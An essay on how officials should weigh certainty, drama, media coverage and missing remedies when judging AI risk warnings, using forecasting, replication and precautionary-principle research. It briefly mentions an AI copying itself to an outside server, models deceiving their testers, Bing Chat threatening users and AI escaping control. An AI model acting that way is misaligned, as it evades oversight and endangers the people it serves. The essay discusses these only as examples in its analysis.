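Some forecasters are right to be confident. From 2011 to 2013 a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock's team won. Each forecast's score was the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores were better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Saying 90% therefore beats saying 60% only if such events happen more than 75% of the time. Tetlock's earlier experts, whose 90% forecasts came true about 70% of the time, would have done better by saying 60%.

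In the tournament, Tetlock's team found that its pooled forecasts were underconfident. According to Tetlock and colleagues, a statistical method that pushed the crowd's average closer to 0 or 1 improved accuracy by a further 35% over simple averaging. Individual forecasters on the team showed very little overconfidence, about as little as weather forecasters. A listener who discounted every probability near 0 or 1 would have underrated some of the best forecasts in the tournament.

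Confident wording may even be a good sign in published research. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) examined 299 studies in psychology and behavioural economics that other teams had tried to repeat, of which 42% replicated. They counted words from standard lists in each original study and controlled for its topic, design, statistics and authors. Studies with more words from the "certainty" list were more likely to replicate, while those with more vague wording, positive emotion or use of "we" were less likely to. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that researchers have a sense of how solid their results are, and that those with weak results may try harder to persuade.

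The evidence for this effect is weak. The coefficient for certainty words was 0.301 with a standard error of 0.149, which is barely statistically significant, and testing about sixty word lists should produce around three significant results by chance. The list is also a crude measure of confidence. Its most common words in these studies included "all", "completed" and "total", which also appear in plain factual statements such as "all participants completed the task". Adding every measured feature of a study's text to the other information improved the model's predictions only from 0.696 to 0.725, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Still, replication is a better test of soundness than journal prestige.

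How well an eyewitness's confidence indicates accuracy depends on when the witness expresses it. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When she first picked him from photographs, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and said "I think this is the guy." She grew more certain after the police confirmed her choice.

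Cases like this have led several American courts to tell juries that confidence is a poor guide. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that this lesson is too broad. They reviewed simulated crimes and police field studies in which the lineup was fair, the officer gave no hints, and someone recorded the witness's confidence immediately. In those conditions, confidence and accuracy were strongly related, and highly confident witnesses were rarely wrong about a suspect. Low confidence at the first identification was a warning sign under any procedure. Witnesses had initially shown low confidence when identifying most of the people whom DNA evidence later cleared. Other researchers, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, argue that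 confidence can still be informative when the procedure is imperfect.

An AI expert testifying to a legislature is more like Thompson at the trial than Thompson at the lineup, because the expert may have repeated the claim for years among people who agree with it. If the expert wrote down an estimate before taking up the cause, that estimate would be better evidence. The comparison is still loose, because Thompson had seen the man she was trying to identify, while nobody has seen what superintelligence would do. It fits much better when a researcher describes what an AI system did in a test.

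### How listeners treat confidence

Advice to distrust certainty goes against a tendency to prefer confident advisers. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and two of them also showed that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought he was.

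Listeners can reverse that preference for confident speakers when they learn of a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues gave people testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. According to the British Psychological Society's account, people at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts. People seem to acquire this sensitivity to calibration, since adults in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* discredited badly calibrated informants and children of five and six did not.

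Some listeners are wary of high confidence from the outset. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappears when the situation leaves little uncertainty, so these listeners seem to consider whether anyone could know enough to justify an adviser's confidence.

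Policymakers who hear about AI risk seldom get the correction that Tenney's participants got, because with a claim about extinction there is no earlier mistake to expose. Even when a forecast fails, the forecaster can explain it away. Tetlock's experts said that the event had almost happened or that it would happen later, and an AI forecaster can say the same when the predicted year passes without the event.

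### Certainty about AI

A policymaker who applied this cue to AI would discount both "doom is near certain" and "there is no risk", but not "a 10% chance of catastrophe", though someone who says that may be thoroughly alarmed. Tetlock's figures don't show how much to discount the two extremes. His experts were wrong 15% of the time when they said "no chance", but we can't assume the same rate for claims that AI poses no risk. He chose questions with three reasonable answers, so on average each answer was right a third of the time. For events that hardly ever happen, people who say "no chance" are nearly always right, and the experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is such an event.

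A speaker who gives a moderate probability may not have good grounds for it. An estimate of 10% may come from a careful model or from a wish to sound reasonable, and the overconfident experts in Tetlock's research also gave numbers.

Certainty should not count against a statement about a small fact that someone has checked. For example, adding "perhaps" to AI Impacts' unhedged statement about the missing column in Armstrong and Sotala's data would make it less accurate, because anyone can open the spreadsheet and check. A speaker may be entitled to certainty about one claim but not another. A researcher can be sure that a model deceived its testers last week, but should be much less sure what its successors will do in ten years.

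When an expert sounds certain, that is still a reason to ask for a number. Some experts who sound certain will say 99%, and others will say 70%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, so cautious wording can be as vague as bold wording.

The second thing to ask is what would change an expert's estimate. Tetlock had experts estimate in advance how likely an event was if their own view of the world was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, which gives some event a 20% chance, while the rival view gives it 60%. If the event happens, her odds should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or about 57% confidence. Collins reports that foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by 19%. In this example, a fox's confidence would drop to about 66% and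 a hedgehog's only to about 76%.

An official could ask an AI expert for the same two estimates about an event whose outcome will be known within a year or two. If the expert thinks the event is equally likely on both views, its outcome can't help settle the dispute, and the official should ask about a different event. An expert who can't name any event that would change how likely they think the claim is may still be right, but the official will learn nothing more about the claim by waiting.

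## Are dramatic or widely reported warnings more often wrong?

Tetlock's 28,000 forecasts provide evidence on certainty as a cue, but nobody has collected anything comparable on drama or media attention. The evidence on these two cues comes partly from psychology and medicine, where researchers have checked which published findings hold up, and partly from attempts to judge old health and environmental warnings with decades of hindsight. Editors favour dramatic claims, so the two cues usually occur together, but most of these studies measured only one of them.

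### Surprising findings

Surprise is the nearest thing to drama that anyone has measured in published research. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals in 2008. It used samples large enough to give each study, on average, a 92% chance of detecting the effect first reported. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported a positive result, only 35 produced one again, compared with about 89 expected if all the original effects had been real and accurately measured.

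The correlation between how surprising a result was and whether it replicated was −0.244. If the chance of replication falls steadily as results become more surprising, about 46% of the less surprising half would replicate, and about 26% of the more surprising half. Someone who knows only that a result is in the more surprising half should raise their estimate of the chance that it will fail to replicate from 64% to 74%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, close to the 1.5 in the earlier worked example.

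With 97 studies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.4. The estimate also depends on what counts as a successful replication. When the test was whether the original effect fell within the new study's margin of error, the correlation with surprise was only −0.113.

The strength of the original evidence was a better guide to whether a study would replicate. One measure of that strength is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Of the studies with a p-value below 0.001, 20 of 32 replicated, compared with 2 of 11 with a p-value above 0.04. A legislator's aide could find the p-value in a paper without understanding the experiment.

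A result that conflicts with what people already know starts with a lower chance of being true, so it remains less likely than an expected result backed by equally good evidence. Surprise is therefore a reason for doubt, but only if the surprised person knows the subject. Something that startles a legislator may be routine to researchers. A warning can also be dramatic without being surprising. For example, no seismologist would be surprised to hear that a severe earthquake will hit California one day.

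### Findings the press picks up

The largest study of media coverage is *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). It used a machine-learning model trained on the text of 388 studies that other teams had already repeated. The model estimated how likely 14,126 papers were to replicate, covering nearly everything that six leading psychology journals published over twenty years. Papers that drew more media attention had lower estimated chances of replicating.

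Yang's explanation, in the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*, is that surprising results are both less likely to replicate and more likely to attract reporters. If he is right, once a reader knows a result is surprising, its media coverage adds little information about whether it will replicate. Times Higher Education reports that the three researchers call it "unwise" to judge a paper's merit by its media coverage. They seem to worry mainly that readers will take coverage as an endorsement.

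The result depends on the model's estimates, since nobody repeated the 14,126 studies. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries in the model's training data, and three papers labelled both as replicated and as not replicated. Removing these errors did not worsen the model's performance, and the corrected version classified 70% of papers correctly. More seriously, they found that the scores tracked features of the writing, such as the number of nouns. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* adds that the 14,126 papers came from very different journals and subfields than the 388. So the correlation with media attention may partly reflect the writing styles or subfields that reporters like.

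*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared individual studies with later meta-analyses, which pool all the studies on a question. The sample included 4,723 studies that linked a disease to a risk factor or biological marker. Newspapers had covered 156 of them, and the meta-analyses confirmed 76 of those, or 48.7%. Judging whether the covered studies were wrong more often also requires the confirmation rate for the other 4,567.

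A more useful cue is whether a study was the first to report a link. Among the studies that newspapers covered, the meta-analyses confirmed 34% of first reports and 56% of later ones, so being first is a cue that a finding won't be confirmed, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Newspapers covered 13.1% of first studies but only 2.4% of later ones, and they covered none of the 174 first studies that had found no effect. They ran 234 articles on the 35 first studies that the meta-analyses failed to confirm, but Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found only four articles that reported a refutation. Checking whether later studies have found the same thing is therefore a better use of a policymaker's time than counting headlines.

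In cancer biology, studies that drew more attention seem to have been more reliable. *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses through evidence maps* reports that studies that replicated fully had attracted more online attention than those that replicated partly or not at all. Distrusting studies because they were widely covered would have misled people in this field.

### Why a warning differs from a laboratory finding

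When psychology findings fail to replicate, the likely cause is a selection process that most warnings don't go through. Small studies sometimes find large effects by luck, and because journals prefer positive results, those findings get published. Another team that repeats the experiment is unlikely to have the same luck. A warning about superintelligence has not been selected this way. It rests mainly on argument, which can't be tested by repeating a study with a larger sample.

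People can also act on a warning and stop it from coming true, whereas believing a psychology result doesn't make it replicate. The laboratory evidence applies best when the AI claim is a new experimental result, such as a report that a model deceived its testers. Policymakers can reasonably give such a report slightly less weight until another team has tried to replicate the result.

### Warnings judged with hindsight

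The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest to testing whether widely reported warnings are more often wrong. He judged 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on topics such as fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills, against what scientists had learned 30 to 50 years later. Some were "hyped", meaning that the source or the journalists had made unusual efforts to increase coverage. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, quotes his finding that hyped warnings were "no more or less likely to be valid" than others.

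With 31 cases, Mazur could easily have missed a likelihood ratio as modest as 1.5. He did find that warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared alone also proved true more often than those that came when the news was already full of other health threats.

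His result on sources is hard to apply to AI because much of the leading research happens inside companies that sell the technology. His result on timing would count somewhat against the warnings of autumn 2026, which came in a cluster, but it is not a reliable guide here because the same events prompted many of those warnings.

Hansen and Tickner examined alleged false alarms one by one in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Their chapter appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a project on how soon governments could have acted on hazards. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them from a handful of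 books.

To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

- the US government's decision in 1971 to have more corn planted, in the mistaken belief that a crop blight would return;
- the 1977 requirement to label the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer;
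- the 1976 programme to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu;
- the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several harms, or the remedy had carried its own risks.

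Four out of 88 can't be taken as the rate at which warnings fail, because the 88 are cases that critics of regulation chose to complain about rather than a sample of warnings, and the strict definition removes some warnings that were plainly false. One of the 88 is the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner accept that large studies found no link, but they don't count it among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense for their question, which was whether precaution leads to over-regulation, but for a policymaker who wants to know how often alarming claims are wrong, it is a clear example of a wrong one.

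In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that an earlier version of the study judged whether risks were real using criteria that could make even a nonexistent risk look real. For example, the criteria counted an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, was real.

A warning can be right that a harm exists and still greatly exaggerate its size. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because a 1996 US government assessment found damage to certain sensitive forests, although most forests were not known to be affected. The same difficulty arises with AI, where much of the dispute is about the size of the risk.

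The swine flu warning of 1976 was a false alarm that policymakers could not have detected by listening for an alarmist tone. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts feared an epidemic the following winter, partly because no new strain had ever appeared without one. They also theorized, based on the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968, that major epidemics came every eleven years. Officials tried to keep the media from presenting the outbreak as "gloom and doom". The government vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. Some of the experts' reasoning was respectable, so the warning may have been sounder than its outcome suggests.

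Collections of ignored warnings have the opposite bias. The Agency's first volume, in 2001, included only cases in which nobody acted on early warnings in time. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary but received none they thought suitable. A reader who knew only that volume would conclude that warnings are nearly always right.

*Warnings* (2017), by former White House counterterrorism official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, has the same problem. The book begins with people who foresaw disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, but were not heeded. From these cases Clarke and Eddy derive questions about the warning, the decision-makers, the warner and the critics. These include whether the warner has proven expertise and argues from data, and whether critics are answering the evidence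 or rejecting the claim because it sounds outlandish and is unprecedented.

These questions are sensible, and they include outlandishness as a reason that audiences wrongly dismiss warnings. But Clarke and Eddy drew them from warners who were right. They describe these warners as anxious and often abrasive, which is also true of many people whose warnings are wrong. They also apply their questions to living people whose warnings nobody can check yet, including Yudkowsky.

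### Disasters that people prevented

*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur when a warning is issued. Taken literally, this definition counts every disaster that people prevented because of a warning as a false alarm.

The ozone layer is the standard example of a warning that people acted on in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer has since begun to recover. Someone who looked only at the outcome might think the chemists had exaggerated. We know they hadn't, because scientists measured the damage and worked out the chemistry before the worst could happen.

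The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists it among the cases that the Agency might later examine as needless precautions. Countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But those countries also benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for everyone. The fault was real, but nobody knows how much damage it would have done without the repairs.

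A likelihood ratio shows how much a listener should change their mind about a warning when no disaster follows. Suppose that if a warning is sound, the chance of disaster is 90% if nobody acts and 5% if people do. If the warning is unsound, there is no danger either way. When nobody acts and no disaster follows, the odds that the warning was unsound rise tenfold, so a listener who started at 50% should now be 91% sure it was unsound. When people do act and no disaster follows, the ratio is only about 1.05, so the listener should move from 50% to 51%.

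The same will apply if AI companies add safeguards and a predicted harm fails to appear. Alarmed people will credit the safeguards, and dismissive people will say there was never any danger. A policymaker could learn more from tests of the system before the company added the safeguards, or from a similar system released without them.

### The "crying wolf" argument

People who say that AI's critics have cried wolf may mean that the public will stop listening, or that it should. On the first claim, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* notes that earlier research had found little evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings, but its own analysis of American tornadoes found more deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms. This gives advocates a reason to be careful, and officials a reason to explain why a predicted event didn't happen, as the briefing note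 recommends.

A source can be wrong most of the time and still be worth acting on, so frequent false alarms don't necessarily justify ignoring it. Over one five-year period, 74% of US tornado warnings were false alarms. Someone who hears such a warning should still take shelter, because a one-in-four chance of a tornado is far higher than usual and an hour in the basement is a minor inconvenience.

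Whether a failed AI warning counts against the next one depends first on what the warner predicted. If Coxon's statement that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" meant a 10% chance, humanity's survival into 2030 would raise the odds that he was wrong by a factor of only 1.1, compared with a factor of 10 if he meant 90%.

However, repeated failures can be evidence against a forecaster. If someone gives ten separate 10% warnings and none come true, that is a mild reason for doubt, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get the same result about 35% of the time. After thirty such failures, the figure would be about 4%, and the doubt should be serious. These figures apply only to separate predictions, so a warning repeated thirty times counts once.

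A false alarm is stronger evidence against a later warning if the same reasoning produced both. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since cited the episode as proof that AI companies exaggerate. The episode is some evidence that OpenAI overestimated what people would soon do with a weak text generator, but we can learn very little from it about whether a far more capable system would escape human control, because that claim involves a different danger and a different argument. If a forecaster had wrongly predicted catastrophe from GPT-2 and its next two successors, each time for the same reason, we would have good grounds to doubt that reasoning.

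Alarms by other people about other technologies are even weaker evidence. Russell's failed forecast about nuclear war counts against Yudkowsky only if alarms about new technology often fail, as Krueger's heuristic assumes. Nobody has a fair count of how often they do. Critics of regulation have compiled lists of false alarms, and the European Environment Agency has compiled warnings that governments should have heeded. Mazur's 31 cases include both kinds, but they concern health hazards and date from half a century ago or earlier.

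A policymaker who has lost patience with one AI forecaster should look for someone with a better record, or for different evidence, before deciding that the danger is small. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the villagers had good reason to stop trusting the boy, but his lies were not evidence of how many wolves were in the hills, and their mistake was to have no other lookout.

### How much weight to give each cue

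Surprise is a modest reason to doubt a single new experimental result. If a policymaker would otherwise give a striking AI test result a 50% chance of holding up, a likelihood ratio of 1.6 against it would lower that to about 38%. Psychology may be a poor guide to the exact figure, and one successful replication by another team should count for more than the surprise. Heavy press coverage of the same result adds little further reason for doubt, because the reporters were probably responding to the surprise.

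For warnings about future hazards, the best available estimate for media coverage is a ratio of 1, meaning that wide coverage doesn't help distinguish right warnings from wrong ones. Tetlock found a mild link between fame and error, but this doesn't change the estimate because it concerned famous forecasters, not widely reported claims. Nobody has measured how dramatic warnings are, so there is no such estimate for drama.

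Drama cannot help policymakers tell sound warnings of human extinction from unsound ones, because every such warning describes the most extreme outcome there is. A person who distrusts these warnings for being dramatic is in effect claiming that they are hardly ever sound, and needs to defend that claim with evidence about the danger.

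## Does it matter whether a claim tells you what to do?

People who complain that an AI warning isn't actionable could mean that it includes no remedy, that it is too vague to guide any decision, or that they dislike the remedy it includes. "AI systems may learn to deceive their testers, and nobody knows how to prevent it" is reasonably clear but includes no remedy. "AI will bring grave dangers if we aren't careful" is vague. Yudkowsky's call to shut down all large training runs is a specific remedy, and people who call it unactionable usually mean that they find it unacceptable or can't imagine governments agreeing to it.

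Vagueness is the only one of these faults that affects whether anyone can check the claim. A prediction of "grave dangers" can't be checked because almost any bad news would fit it and it has no deadline. But in January 2029 we could check a claim that by the end of 2028 an AI system will copy itself to a server outside its developer's control and run there for a week. We would look for the same evidence whether the person making the claim had no idea how to prevent this or wanted to ban AI research altogether.

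A vague claim is, if anything, more likely to be true than a specific one, because more outcomes would make it true. For example, "AI will cause serious harm" must be at least as probable as any specific AI disaster, because every such disaster would involve AI causing serious harm. But a listener who accepts the vague claim learns very little. The sensible response is to ask the speaker for an event and a date, and then judge the answer.

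A claim can also be true without offering a remedy. In 1982, American doctors were warning that a new disease, AIDS, destroyed patients' immune systems and killed many of them. The doctors didn't know what caused it, and there was no drug to treat it until 1987. Their warning was still true and important.

Those doctors are also a counterexample to the argument that anyone who sincerely feared a disaster would have a remedy. Finding a danger and finding a way to prevent it can take different skills. A missing remedy might still be a weak sign that the speaker hasn't thought about the problem for long, but nobody appears to have measured whether warnings without remedies are more often unsound.

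### Solution aversion

People let their opinion of a remedy affect whether they believe in the problem. Campbell and Kay (2014) named this tendency in *Solution Aversion* and tested it in four studies, three on environmental issues and one on crime.

In the climate experiment in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a policy of government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated a free-market policy, such as innovation in green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market policy. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

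The crime experiment found a similar effect among liberals. Participants read about violent home break-ins, along with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposal was for looser laws.

These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment was the largest and its participants were evenly divided, each percentage for Republicans comes from fewer than 50 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 points. The participants were also not officials, who might be better at separating a problem from a policy because they have more practice, or worse because they have more at stake.

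Both groups of Republicans had read the same temperature forecast, and a carbon tax is not evidence about temperature. A scientist who wanted a carbon tax before studying the climate could have a motive to exaggerate the warming, and suspicion would then be fair. But the evidence for it would be the scientist's history, not the listener's dislike of the tax. A warning paired with strict regulation would also seem suspect to one legislator and not to a colleague in the other party, so a listener's dislike of the proposed policy can't sort sound claims from unsound ones.

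Later experiments show that proposing a remedy can make a speaker seem more or less credible. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 American adults read a newspaper piece by a scientist called Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Every version on a topic gave the same facts about the risk. Some ended there, some added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand-washing, and some added a controversial one, such as compulsory flu shots. Participants then rated Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale.

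| Topic | Effect of adding a mild proposal | Effect of adding a controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | No clear effect | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | No clear effect |

The changes are small, and participants' political views didn't explain why the topics differed. Beall and colleagues suggest the reason is that compulsory flu shots felt more personal than the controversial proposal for severe weather, which was to limit building near the coast.

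In an experiment with 1,915 people, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020, *Don’t Tell Me What to Do*) found that recommending changes in personal behaviour made readers less inclined to believe that climate change was speeding up and less trusting of climate scientists. By contrast, a much-cited 2011 study found that among people who strongly believed that the world is just, frightening climate messages increased skepticism if they offered no solution and reduced it if they did. But Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*), who include both of the original researchers, call that study underpowered and propose repeating it with 6,860 participants.

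No published experiment appears to have tested solution aversion on AI risk, but one survey suggests it hasn't yet divided the American parties over AI in general. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that the parties differ in their views on regulating AI but not in how concerned they are about it. If dislike of regulation were strongly suppressing concern, we would expect a gap in concern too. However, the survey asked about AI in daily life, and people may react differently to an extinction warning that comes with a demand to halt the industry.

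*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) found in four experiments that pairing an issue with a liberal or conservative solution polarised people's views of how important the issue was. Both aversion and attraction to the solution contributed. A legislator who finds an AI warning hard to believe could imagine hearing it with a remedy she likes, such as a prize for private safety research instead of a licensing system. If the warning then seems more plausible, her doubts came at least partly from her view of the licensing system.

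### The case for ignoring claims that change no decision

An official could accept all of this and still have a good reason to set aside a claim that comes with no remedy. Officials have limited time to divide among dangers. If a legislator would do the same things whether or not a claim is true, finding out won't improve her decisions, so she can set the claim aside until there is something to decide. Butterick's complaint that catastrophe scenarios are "unhelpful" makes most sense as an argument of this kind, and so does the rule on Krueger's list about dangers that are too far off to work on now.

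But an official can also decide to find out more. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and that it would do 100 units of damage if it were real and nobody acted. Doing nothing would then lead to an average of 10 units of damage, so she wouldn't immediately use a remedy that costs 20. A reliable test would let her use the remedy only if the danger turned out to be real. Her average loss would fall from 10 to 2 (10% of 20), so the test is worth buying at any price below 8.

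Now suppose there is no remedy. A test that could only confirm the danger would be worth nothing to her unless it gave people time to prepare. A research programme might be worth more. Say it would establish whether the danger is real and, if so, have a 50% chance of finding a remedy that costs 20 and prevents all the damage. Its value is:

chance the danger is real × chance of finding a remedy × (damage prevented − cost of the remedy) = 0.1 × 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 4

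The programme is worth funding if it costs less than 4, even though nobody could name a remedy when the official heard the warning. If she had put the chance of danger at 1%, the programme would be worth only 0.4. So she has to estimate how likely the danger is before she can decide how much to spend, and she can't base that estimate on the lack of a remedy.

A defender of the cue could object that this arithmetic gives too much weight to speculative warnings. Anyone can make a research programme look worthwhile by naming an enormous loss, and an official who funded every such programme would soon run out of money. This objection is serious when the probability is a guess, and it is a reason to demand good grounds for the probability and to begin with cheap research that could quickly show whether the danger deserves more. The official also needs to consider how long the research would take,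 because it is safe to put off a claim only if there will still be time to find a remedy later.

The arithmetic also assumes that officials want the answer. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* gives some reason to doubt this. After a large experiment showed that a widely used programme didn't work, policymakers who had been too optimistic about it revised their views but also became less interested in running experiments.

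### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers who advise governments on AI disagree about how much evidence officials should have before they act. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Narayanan and fifteen others argued that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. Their argument is persuasive because a strict rule based on a poor understanding of the danger may restrict the wrong thing and be hard to undo.

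Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. (Krueger also drew up the list of heuristics.) Much of what officials need to know is inside the companies they might regulate, and those companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since an internal email about a hazard can help the other side in a lawsuit, so waiting will not produce those records.

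They also warn that a record of safe operation can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They think weak evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to hurry with process rules. Their fifteen proposals include registering the most advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None of these requires officials to decide first which AI danger is real, so they suit a warning that has no remedy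 yet.

They may underrate the burden of registration. They call its downside "practically negligible" because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, and they weigh that against a long list of large risks from AI. A fair comparison would weigh it against how much of that risk the paperwork would remove, which nobody knows. They do point out that the major developers have already promised some of the more burdensome measures, such as risk assessments, which makes it harder for those companies to call the burden unbearable.

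In July 2025, Bommasani and nineteen colleagues set out a position much closer to their critics'. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to delay regulation, and said that policymakers should act even while the evidence is incomplete. They proposed incentives for testing models before release, mandatory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers. The two groups still differ, partly because Casper and colleagues would be more willing to require companies to assess risks, while Bommasani's group would encourage them to.

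Bommasani's group want evidence to be actionable as well as credible, meaning that it helps officials see where to intervene. They recommend studying marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technologies. If a chatbot gives a would-be bioterrorist little that a search engine doesn't, restricting the chatbot will achieve little, and officials might do better to tighten controls on companies that sell biological materials. Those controls would help even if the warning about AI proved wrong. The comparison is less useful for the fear that an AI system will escape human control, because search engines pose no such danger and AI would add all of the risk.

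This is a sensible way to decide which studies to commission, but not which warnings are true, because a study that doesn't point to an intervention may still be accurate. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, before anyone had detected damage to it. *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that Casper and colleagues quote, describes how such predictions prompted people to look for the damage. If officials had disbelieved the chemists until someone found damage, they would have had less reason to pay for the search.

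Bommasani's group also suggest that governments agree in advance on how they will respond if particular evidence appears, as they already do in disaster planning. An official could treat an AI warning the same way when she can't act on it yet. She would write down how likely she thinks the danger is and what would make her return to it, then move on to other work. If someone finds a workable remedy two years later, she will see from her note that she once gave the danger a one-in-ten chance, which is a reason to consider the remedy. She wouldn't have that reason if she had dismissed the warning as false because it didn't include a remedy.

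## Do the cues treat alarmed and dismissive claims equally?

An official who marks down claims for being dramatic, certain, popular with the media or short of remedies treats both sides equally only if both can avoid these cues without changing what they claim. Otherwise, she may favor one side while believing she is judging only how people argue.

### Four statements, scored

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligent AI. The title is about as categorical as an alarmed statement can be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), was also alarmed but more careful. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote on September 6 that the time "calls for extreme caution" and that he was concerned nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so fast. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling where necessary, and he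 asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

On the dismissive side, LeCun said in an interview published on October 1, 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Four researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, were more cautious in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). They granted that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility", but called it extremely unlikely and argued that it should not be a global priority.

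| Statement (illustration only) | Drama | Certainty | Media attention | Lack of actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
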